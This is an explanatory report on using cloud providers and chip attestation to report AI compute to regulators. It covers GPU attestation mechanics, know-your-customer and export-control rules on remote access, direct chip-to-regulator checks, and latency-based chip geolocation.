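# Cloud providers as intermediaries for hardware-attested compute reports

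## How a chip's signed evidence can reach a regulator

A hardware-attested compute report describes AI chips and their use, based at least partly on digital signatures from the chips. In attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and state, and a remote party checks the signature. Cloud customers already use attestation to confirm that a rented machine is genuine and runs the software they expect before they load private data onto it. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that governments use the same signatures to learn which chips exist, where they are and how much computing they do.

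Some governments already have rules based on computing power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for developers above a compute threshold and for cloud companies that host very large clusters. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both regimes, like the UK's voluntary one, depend on self-reported figures with no independent technical check. The US order was also based on the assumption that cloud providers would be reliable intermediaries, which nobody has tested against a party trying to deceive the regulator.

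A cloud provider owns or operates chips and rents their use to customers, so it stands between the chips and everyone outside the data center. The provider could pass a chip's evidence to a regulator, check it on the regulator's behalf, or add information the chip doesn't have. These jobs can be split among different parties.

### One attestation, step by step

The NVIDIA H100, for example, is a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind companies use to train large models. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the chip attests. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in much of the rest by instrumenting the open parts of NVIDIA's driver and intercepting the driver's exchanges with the chip.

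During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on each chip, and only a small security processor on the same chip can read it. This protected part of the chip is the root of trust. Attestation depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge the chip's statements. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts this with secure boot, an older feature that stops a device from loading unapproved software and needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite.

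When the chip powers on, it runs code from read-only memory. That code checks the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) before handing over control, and each piece checks the next in the same way. During this process, the hardware takes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code or configurations. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the original changes at all. The chip then combines its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign the evidence. A chip with altered firmware would therefore derive a different key.

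The verifier (the party that will judge the evidence) generates a nonce (a fresh random number) and sends it with a request for a report. The chip includes the nonce in what it signs. Without a nonce, an operator could save one good report and keep submitting copies of it. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference architecture for attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues caution that a matching nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the request went out. The chip may have recorded the values inside the report long before, at boot.

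The verifier must also check that the signing key belongs to a real NVIDIA chip. It collects a chain of five certificates, each signed with the key above it. The fused device key signs the certificate for the attestation key, an NVIDIA provisioning authority signs the certificate for the device key, and the chain continues up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two of the five certificates come from the chip and three from the driver on the host machine. The verifier replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It then asks an NVIDIA service whether every certificate in the chain is still valid.

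The verifier's last step is to compare the chip's report with reference values, which are the hashes that genuine firmware should produce. The H100's report holds 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier looks up the reference values for those versions and checks them against the report record by record. If even one doesn't match, the verifier can conclude that the chip is not in the expected state. NVIDIA publishes the reference values through a public service, and the IETF gives the service's address and query format on its wiki, so an outside verifier can obtain the values without going through the cloud provider.

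Passing GPU verification does not show that the host's driver is unmodified. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver on the host. A reply explained that the chip measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, not the driver itself. Checking the driver requires a separate attestation by the machine's central processor (CPU). Evidence about a whole server therefore has at least two signed parts, one from the CPU and one from each GPU.

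### Roles and message patterns

RFC 9334 names the parties to this exchange. The attester is the device that produces evidence, which is raw signed data. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party, which in compute reporting is the regulator, acts on that result. The manufacturer usually fills two supporting roles. As endorser, it vouches for the integrity of the device's signing, and as reference value provider, it supplies the known-good hashes. One organisation may hold several roles. NVIDIA, for example, makes the chips, publishes the reference values, reports certificate status and runs a verification service.

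The architecture has no specific role for a cloud provider. A provider may only carry messages between the other parties, or it may run the verifier or even form part of the attester. The last is possible because the architecture allows for composite devices, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from many smaller ones and adds its own statement about how they fit together. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large router whose main slot reports on behalf of the rest. In a hall of several thousand GPUs, the obvious candidate for lead attester is a management machine that belongs to the provider, so the provider would be the one stating which chips make up the cluster.

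Evidence can travel in two basic patterns. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets a signed result back, and keeps it to show to whoever asks, as a traveller does with a passport. In compute reporting, the chip's evidence goes to a verifier such as NVIDIA's service, the provider stores the result, and the regulator receives the result without the evidence behind it. This requires little work from the regulator, which has to trust only the verifier's signing key. However, the provider can present the same result more than once, so the regulator has to decide how old a result may be.

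In the background-check model, the chip (the attester) sends its evidence across the provider's network to the regulator (the relying party). The regulator passes the evidence, without interpreting it, to a verifier of its own choosing and receives the result. RFC 9334 also describes a variant in which the relying party runs the verifier itself. In this model, the regulator's side issues the nonce and so controls the timing. The drawback is that the regulator also receives the raw evidence, including device identifiers and exact firmware versions, which help an attacker who obtains them.

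### What a compute report would contain

A regulator interested in compute would want to know at least four things about a chip: its identity, its location, how much work it has done, and for whom. Of these, today's signatures cover the chip's identity.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in its attestation results, which include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off and whether the nonce matched. There is no field for location, amount of use or customer. The identifier proves that a particular genuine chip answered. To learn whose chip it is, a regulator needs a chip registry, which lists the chips that exist, who holds them and where they should be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one that it rates as feasible within a year. Owners or data-centre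 operators would register their chips with a central regulator, and every sale would update the entry.

Location would have to be added to a chip's signed evidence. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's signed measurements do not show where a machine physically is. The IETF's *RFC 9711*, the standard format for attestation messages, defines optional fields for latitude and longitude, time since boot and number of boots. But a GPU in a rack has no trustworthy source for its own coordinates.

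To get round this, the usual proposal has a server at a known location send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds cannot have come from more than 150 × *t* kilometres away. A reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and timings from several servers narrow the area. The chip signs only the reply, and the outside servers work out the location. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term and cites an estimate of under $1 million for set-up and several years of upkeep.

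Signed evidence of how much a chip has been used is harder to produce, though chips already collect much of the underlying data. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, memory traffic and power, but its makers meant them for debugging, and firmware interfaces can reach them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a version built for governance would need a meter on the chip, a protected environment that reads it, and a device key that signs the reading. They relay an argument for counting clock cycles because these are fairly easy to track and a decent proxy for training operations. Ansari repeats an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry them.

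NVIDIA currently offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, in which the operator installs a small program, an agent, on each GPU machine. The agent fetches signed integrity measurements, which NVIDIA's verifier checks daily or on demand and marks as pass or fail. It also streams utilisation, temperature and power readings, but NVIDIA does not say that the chip signs these readings. The signed integrity check, known as attestation, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the service also monitors older Hopper chips. TechSpot reported that the software can pinpoint where each GPU is operating, but NVIDIA describes only groups of machines that the operator has enrolled at the same site.

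The chip cannot identify the customer, because a GPU receives work from a virtual machine and holds no record of who pays for it or who owns the company that pays. That information comes from the provider's accounts and from know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it.

### What the provider runs, and what confidential computing takes away

The provider controls several layers between a customer's program and the bare chip. The lowest layer consists of the host machine's firmware and a separate management controller that lets staff configure the server remotely. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, sits above the operating system. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that in a standard set-up the hypervisor manages each customer's memory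 and can therefore read it. The provider also runs the network, which carries every message in or out of the machines, and the scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips. Its billing system and logs record chip-hours, the type and number of accelerators, how they connect, power draw and bandwidth. Ansari considers these records the most readily available source of monitoring data, since providers already collect them for their own purposes.

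Confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to hide a customer's code and data from the machine's operator, takes part of this control away from the provider. Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine and encrypt its memory with keys that the hypervisor cannot access. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current arrangement, in which the host can neither read nor alter the virtual machine, encryption protects the link between CPU and GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has been verified. Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, which matters for large training runs and removes what Ansari, writing a few months earlier, treated as the technique's central limit.

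Gu and colleagues measured how much less the host can read when the H100's confidential mode is on. They scanned the chip's whole 16-megabyte space of control registers from the host, first with the mode off and then with it on. The share of reads that returned a usable value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%. The host can still see 1,042 fields, and no public document explains what they do.

The provider still keeps much of its power. The threat model behind these products covers secrecy and integrity but not availability, so the provider can cut off service at any time. Alibaba Cloud tells customers that the host can reset a GPU in confidential mode but cannot read the data on it. The provider can also move GPUs between virtual machines or remove them from the server. It can see memory access patterns and some message metadata, even when it cannot read the contents. Its network, scheduler and billing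 system work as before. A provider that rents out confidential machines therefore cannot see what a customer computes, but it still has a record of how many chips the customer had and for how long.

Confidential computing also complicates reporting. In the set-up that Gu and colleagues examined, the program that requests the GPU's attestation report runs inside the confidential virtual machine, which the customer controls. This suits the product's purpose, which is to reassure the customer about the host, but a regulator may be worried about the customer. O'Gara and colleagues likewise point out that most chip security exists to protect users, whereas monitoring has to treat the user as a possible attacker. A reporting scheme for confidential machines would need either the cooperation of the customer's software or another way to request the report from the chip.

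### Three routes to the regulator

Proposals for compute reporting can assign the jobs of collecting, checking and reporting a chip's evidence in three ways. On the provider route, the cloud provider collects the evidence and reports to the regulator. On the direct route, the regulator itself receives and checks the evidence. On the split route, the provider, the chipmaker and an independent verifier each supply or check part of the evidence.

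| | Provider route | Direct route | Split route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence | The provider's software | The regulator, by querying the chip over the provider's network | The provider collects from the chips and adds its own records |
| Who verifies it | The provider, or a service it selects | The regulator | The chipmaker checks the chip's signature; an independent verifier checks the combined file |
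| Who holds the raw evidence | The provider | The regulator | The verifiers; the regulator gets results and can ask for more |
| Who answers for errors | The provider | The regulator for its checks, the chipmaker for keys and reference values | Each party for its own part, with gaps between parts for the law to assign |

The last row gives natural starting points for liability, though a statute could assign it differently. The regulator has no private connection to the chip, so even on the "direct" route its requests cross the provider's network. Its verifier also still needs the chipmaker's root certificate, revocation service and reference values.

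Parts of the split route exist as commercial products. In Fleet Intelligence, the operator collects the evidence and the chipmaker, NVIDIA, verifies it, although NVIDIA calls the service opt-in and no regulator takes part. Intel runs a verification service that checks the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verifier, and returns a single signed token that includes NVIDIA's result. If NVIDIA's service is slow or down, Intel issues no token, and if the delay is long enough, the nonce can expire.

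The table doesn't show whether the provider summarises the evidence or forwards it unchanged, and this choice affects how much the regulator has to trust the provider. A provider with 10,000 chips could verify them all and file a statement that 10,000 chips passed. The regulator would then have only the provider's word for the number and for the quality of the checks. Alternatively, the provider could pass on the 10,000 signed reports as it received them. RFC 9334 calls this handling evidence as opaque data, and it gives the forwarder no part in judging the contents. The chips' signatures remain intact, so the regulator can repeat any check, and an altered report would fail. However, the regulator can't tell from the signatures whether the provider left out any reports.

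A "sealed" report may be only signed, or it may also be encrypted to the regulator's key. The signature stops the provider from changing the report unnoticed, but the provider can still read it. Encryption would stop the provider from reading it too.

Sealing works only for what the chip has signed. When evidence is unsigned, Birkholz and colleagues assign responsibility for its authenticity and freshness to whoever received it over the trusted channel and passed it on. That rule covers utilisation readings from a host agent today, and would also cover anything drawn from the billing system. A provider's filing would therefore probably include signed chip reports that the regulator can check for itself, and a covering statement about usage and customers that the provider has to vouch for.

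## The case for reporting through the cloud provider

A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many they rent and for how long, because it bills them. Supporters of reporting through the provider want regulators to build on those records. They wrote mostly about identity checks and usage logs, and chip signatures fit into their proposals as a way to back up what the provider reports.

### Know-your-customer checks for compute

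US export controls introduced in October 2022 restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed to address this by requiring compute providers to establish who their customers are before selling them very large amounts of compute, as banks must do before serving clients. US cloud providers had no such obligation in 2023, although Microsoft had suggested one.

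The scheme would use a threshold to cover developers of the most capable models and exclude other customers. Egan and Heim wanted to set it in total operations, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips average 40% of that rate, the job uses about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The bill shows the number of chips and hours, but the provider has to measure or estimate the 40%. Even without that figure, the provider can calculate from the bill that the job used at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at that precision.

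Above the threshold, the provider would collect information about the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The government could also require the provider to turn certain customers away. The regulator would get a small number of reports about high-risk customers, and the provider would keep the rest of the information.

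Egan and Heim favor working through the cloud mainly because it gives a government finer control than export bans do. Once a chip has left the country, nobody can take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the customer's access to it "can be restricted or shut off at any stage". The provider also sees how much compute each customer uses, so a government could allow small experiments and stop a very large training run. For these reasons Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected US providers to lose market share under such a ban while China built up its own capacity.

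A customer could avoid the threshold by splitting a job among several providers and staying below the limit at each. Egan and Heim therefore asked for cooperation among providers and with the government, and for official guidance on what US antitrust law allows competitors to tell one another. If providers in their design report only the customers who cross the threshold, the regulator would receive no reports about the split job.

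### Four jobs for the provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) widened the proposal from identity checks to four roles for providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They intended these duties to supplement rules on AI developers. Such rules, they argued, relied on developers' own reports, and developers had growing incentives to obscure the facts. A provider could supply a second account of the same activity and act as "a first line of detection" when a developer broke the rules.

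As securer, the provider protects models, algorithms and customer data from theft and its own infrastructure from attack. A chip's signed attestation report can show that the chip started with genuine firmware and with debugging off, so a regulator could check that part of the work without taking the provider's word for it. The report doesn't cover locks, guards or staff conduct.

As a record keeper, the provider collects and stores high-level information about how customers use its infrastructure. Heim and colleagues wanted these records to help spot a developer who should have reported a training run but didn't, trace an incident to a real company, and show a government how compute is distributed across the country. Chip signatures would link the records to physical machines. If a provider's records list 512 H100s in a cluster, 512 signed reports with different identifiers would confirm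 that this many genuine chips exist and responded.

Heim and colleagues use "verifier" more broadly than the attestation standards do. In RFC 9334 a verifier checks signed evidence from a device, while theirs checks who customers are, roughly what they are doing, and whether that matches what they have told the government. They judged that providers could probably tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model) and could work out how much compute it had used, based on billing data and basic technical data that are not confidential. But they thought a provider couldn't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety evaluation, without looking at the customer's code and data.

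Attestation could add more to this job than to the other three. If chips signed their own usage counters, the provider could support its estimate of a training run's size with a signed measurement. Confidential computing might also let a customer prove a detail, such as having run a specified evaluation, without showing the provider anything else. Heim and colleagues expected this to need further research and development, and the usage readings that providers currently collect are unsigned.

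As an enforcer, the provider restricts or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules. Heim and colleagues' examples include a developer without a required licence and an AI system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm. A provider can already do this without relying on the chip. Attested evidence would mainly give it better grounds to act, for instance when a customer-controlled machine fails its integrity check.

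Heim and colleagues treat reporting as related to these four roles but distinct from them. The distinction matters for the choice of route because a provider can be the best party to keep customer records without being the best one to relay chip signatures. Their arguments support having providers keep records much more directly than having them relay signatures, since they were writing about information that starts with the provider.

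### Why regulators might start here

The practical argument is that a regulator could deal with the compliance departments of a few hyperscalers much more easily than with every developer or every chip. The largest clusters are expensive, so many AI developers rent them. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers were doing the most advanced work at or with a small group of hyperscalers, of which they named Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as the most notable.

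Some of the nine companies on the list would be hard to use as intermediaries. Three are Chinese, so a Western regulator could hardly depend on their cooperation. Meta provided its compute mainly to itself, so it had no outside customer to report on. Heim and colleagues wanted the duties to apply inside such companies too, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by classing a training run as internal use. The duties would then cover these companies, but the regulator would lose the second account of the developer's activity, because the developer and the provider would be the same firm.

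Providers already hold billing and usage data, and a reporting duty would ask them to keep some of it longer, put it in a standard form and send part of it on. The direct route would require the regulator to build a system that sends out nonces, receives evidence from a very large number of chips and stores it securely, and the regulator would still need the provider's customer records. Reporting through the provider also leaves fewer trade secrets in government hands, because most of the data stays with the provider.

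Governments have long used private companies in this way. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and to banks, which have similar duties under international anti-money-laundering rules. Some countries make telecoms companies retain data about their customers' activity. Cloud providers already have to detect and report child sexual abuse material in several jurisdictions. These precedents show that governments can impose such duties and that large firms can meet them. They are weaker evidence that the reports would be accurate, since a bank can follow every procedure and still fail to learn who really owns an account.

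The provider's power to suspend a customer is probably the hardest advantage to reproduce with another reporting route. A regulator that received evidence directly from the chips might learn of a prohibited training run, but it would normally have to ask the provider to stop it, whereas the provider can act within minutes.

Both proposals still require government action. Egan and Heim wanted a team within the US Department of Commerce to design, run and enforce the scheme, and to revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Heim and colleagues added that the duties would have to apply in many countries, or AI developers could move their work to places with looser rules.

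### From customer checks to export licences

For years, US export law did not cover cloud rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley.

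Under Executive Order 14110, the government set out to make US providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require this of companies that rent out computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity. Neither the checks nor the reporting covered domestic customers, and Heim and colleagues had wanted to add those who used compute at the scale of the most advanced models.

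In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever the company's offices were. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* restated this requirement in May 2026. A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a nearby data center.

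In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*. Among other things, it added a "red flag" for cloud companies, meaning a warning sign that a company should look into before going ahead with a transaction. The red flag applied when a provider helped certain foreign-owned customers train models whose weights the rule controlled. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

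In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China. Its conditions include checks by the buyer on who will use the chips remotely, a list of those users, and independent laboratory testing of the chips before export. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority the same month.

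### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, while the public could still comment. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The release also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

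Its central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, which the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in a guide for clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The requirement applies wherever the data center is, and BIS will review applications case by case.

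"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would need a little over a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ operations.

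TPP measures how much computing power a customer can call on, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. Egan and Heim's threshold instead counts the operations a customer performs. TPP should be easier to check, because nobody has to estimate how hard the chips worked. A chip's signed report already identifies its model, which determines its TPP. The only other information needed is which customer had access to which chips, and the provider's allocation records contain it.

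An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that operate as one because their network connections let them pool hardware, share work and copy data. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count those sites as one, and to consider keeping compute for Chinese-owned customers separate. The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and the counting method in particular.

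In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask what a data center will do with its chips. BIS requires data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies.

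A data center in Norway might order 2,000 H100s and plan to rent 900 of them, about 14.2 million TPP, to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. An exporter that knows of the plan needs a licence before it ships the chips. If the data center signs up the Singapore company only after the chips arrive, the duty to get a licence falls on the data center's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer, because § 744.24 also covers later changes in use. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a party that had no role in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for small amounts of US content is not available.

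Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold when the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The US government may have little direct power over a foreign operator, but most such operators will want more American chips, so a threat to their supply can influence them. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

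The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Somebody therefore has to establish what the customer is running as well as who the customer is.

The rule contains a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if certain reporting requirements are met. Morrison Foerster says the party that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report, whereas Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the US-headquartered companies file monthly reports. These may often be the same company, as when a US cloud company ships servers to its own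 data center in Malaysia.

In its summary of the rule and its description of the new controls, BIS relies on what companies know, find out about their customers and report. Neither mentions attestation or any other signed evidence from chips. An exporter relies on what the data center's operator discloses about its plans, and the operator relies on what its customers disclose about their owners. The independent laboratory test in the January 2026 rule is a physical check, but it happens before export, so it can't show who uses the chips afterwards.

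Signed evidence could support parts of this system without any change to the threshold. An operator with only 500 H100s and no linked sites could not exceed 12,000,000 TPP, whoever its customers were, and signed reports checked against a chip registry would help to test an operator's claim to be that small. For a larger site, the same evidence would give BIS a verified chip total to compare with the operator's customer records, provided that no chips were missing from the signed reports.

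### The reply to the charge of self-reporting

A provider's report about a customer differs from ordinary self-reporting because the developer and the provider each hold records of the same training run, and a regulator can compare them. This is the reply to critics who object that the provider route replaces one unverified statement with another. A provider that hid half of a customer's chip-hours would also have to explain the payment for them, and the customer would have a matching invoice. The argument works best when the two companies are independent and deal at market prices. It is much weaker when one owns a stake in the other, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that close ties between providers and AI firms complicate oversight.

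Legal liability gives the provider a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking its reports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The "knowledge" standard extends the risk to managers who deliberately avoid learning about a violation. A large US cloud company could also lose contracts, future export licences and some of its share value, so filing a false report for one customer would usually not be worth the risk. A small foreign operator with one dominant customer has less to lose and is harder to prosecute.

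Record-keeping makes liability easier to enforce. US export regulations generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years and to produce them when officials ask, so a provider can't discard the material behind a report after filing it. If evidence of a hidden training run emerges two years later, investigators can check the contracts, invoices and usage logs. Altered or deleted records may themselves become evidence of an offence.

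All of this depends on somebody checking. Heim and colleagues criticised both Executive Order 14110 and the then-proposed EU AI Act for lacking practical means of enforcement, such as random inspections. An auditor can compare invoices with bank payments and customer contracts, but chips that an operator never entered in its books may not appear in any of them. To find those chips, the auditor needs a hardware count from a source other than the operator, such as the chipmaker's sales records, a physical inspection or signed reports from the chips.

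## The case for sending evidence directly from chip to regulator

Supporters of the direct route want the regulator to request signed reports from the chips and check them itself, which would give it a record that the operator did not write. Because a dishonest provider can file the same spreadsheet as an honest one, the regulator would instead send a new random number that only the genuine chip can sign.

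Fisheries regulators already receive some evidence directly from devices. Larger EU fishing vessels must carry a device that automatically transmits their position to the authorities, while the skipper keeps a logbook of the catch. The authorities still need the logbook because the device can't detect what is in the nets, but they can compare it with position data that didn't come from the skipper.

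Chip smuggling is the best practical argument for sending compute evidence directly from chip to regulator, because if reports went through the provider, the company filing them would be the smuggler. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

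Caro (2026) recalls in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. In December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips. Buyers' self-monitoring evidently missed a good deal of diversion. This is weaker evidence against relying on a large cloud company, which has a known address and does not plan to disappear.

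### Training records inside the chip

The idea of using a chip's own records to check its owner goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a three-part scheme for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The owner keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can stockpile untracked chips.

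An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a hidden training run. An inspector who checks one chip at random has a 90% chance of missing the run. If the inspector checks 44, that chance falls to 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. This assumes that each of the 1,000 chips saved a snapshot and that all 10,000 are on the inspector's list.

Shavit's scheme still needs the owner's cooperation, because the regulator can't interpret a snapshot on its own. But the regulator will notice if the owner can't account for a snapshot, whereas under ordinary self-reporting it may never find out about a training run the owner leaves out.

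O'Gara and colleagues extended this line of work in 2025, drawing on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They considered chips that could report their location and their connections to other chips, as well as how much computing they do. The connections matter because separate reports from a thousand chips don't show whether the chips worked on the same job. Encrypted links between chips might help establish this.

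O'Gara and colleagues also saw a benefit for chip owners and chipmakers. If governments could trust evidence of a chip's location, they might not need to extend export controls to third countries that smugglers use. O'Gara and colleagues warned that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, and they left tampering, privacy and development time as open problems.

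### From challenge to checked answer

On the direct route, one check would go roughly as follows:

1. The regulator picks a chip from its registry, generates a nonce, signs the request and notes the time.
2. The request crosses the provider's network. A program on the host machine hands it to the GPU, which has no internet connection of its own.
3. The chip signs a report that includes the nonce.
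4. The chip encrypts the signed report to the regulator's public key, and the host sends it back.
5. The regulator decrypts the report and checks the chipmaker's certificates and the measurements, as any verifier would.
6. The regulator matches the chip's identifier to its registry and records the answer, or the lack of one.

Most of this is ordinary attestation. Encrypting the report for an outside regulator would be new, and the chip would have to use the regulator's real key. If the chip accepted whatever key arrived with the request, the provider could substitute its own key, read the report, and encrypt it again for the regulator. The signature would still be intact, so the regulator wouldn't notice. The chipmaker could prevent this by building the regulator's public key into the firmware, but someone would then have to decide which governments' keys to include.

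With that in place, the provider carries a message it can neither read nor change. It can still refuse to deliver the message, but the regulator chose which chip to query and when, so a missing answer shows up in the regulator's own records.

### Timing the reply to locate the chip

The same exchange can set a maximum distance to the chip if the request comes from a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A 10-millisecond round trip by fibre therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The maximum would be 1,500 kilometres if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

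In general, the greatest possible distance is *v* × (*t* − *s*) / 2, where *v* is the signal speed, *t* is the round-trip time and *s* is the shortest time in which the chip could have signed. Setting *s* to zero is the safe choice when the chip's minimum signing time is unknown. If signing takes at least 5 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit falls to 500 kilometres.

A regulator that expects cheating should use the speed of light in a vacuum instead of the fibre speed, because radio links come close to the vacuum speed and an operator with enough at stake could build one.

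A landmark server in Singapore could check the location of a chip licensed for export to Johor, across the strait in southern Malaysia. If the chip's reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away if the signal travels by fibre, or 600 if it travels at the speed of light. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre or 17 at the speed of light, so a 4-millisecond reply rules Shenzhen out.

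Now suppose a busy network slows Johor's reply to 30 milliseconds. The fibre limit becomes 3,000 kilometres, which includes Shenzhen. The check can't rule out that the chip is in China, but it hasn't shown that the chip is there. The server can try again and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to rule out China.

An operator can therefore make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer, because the chip can't sign a nonce before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. This assumes that the signing key exists only inside that chip, since the timing locates the key rather than the chip itself. If somebody has extracted the key through a physical attack, a computer beside the landmark server could use it to answer at once while the chip ran in another country.

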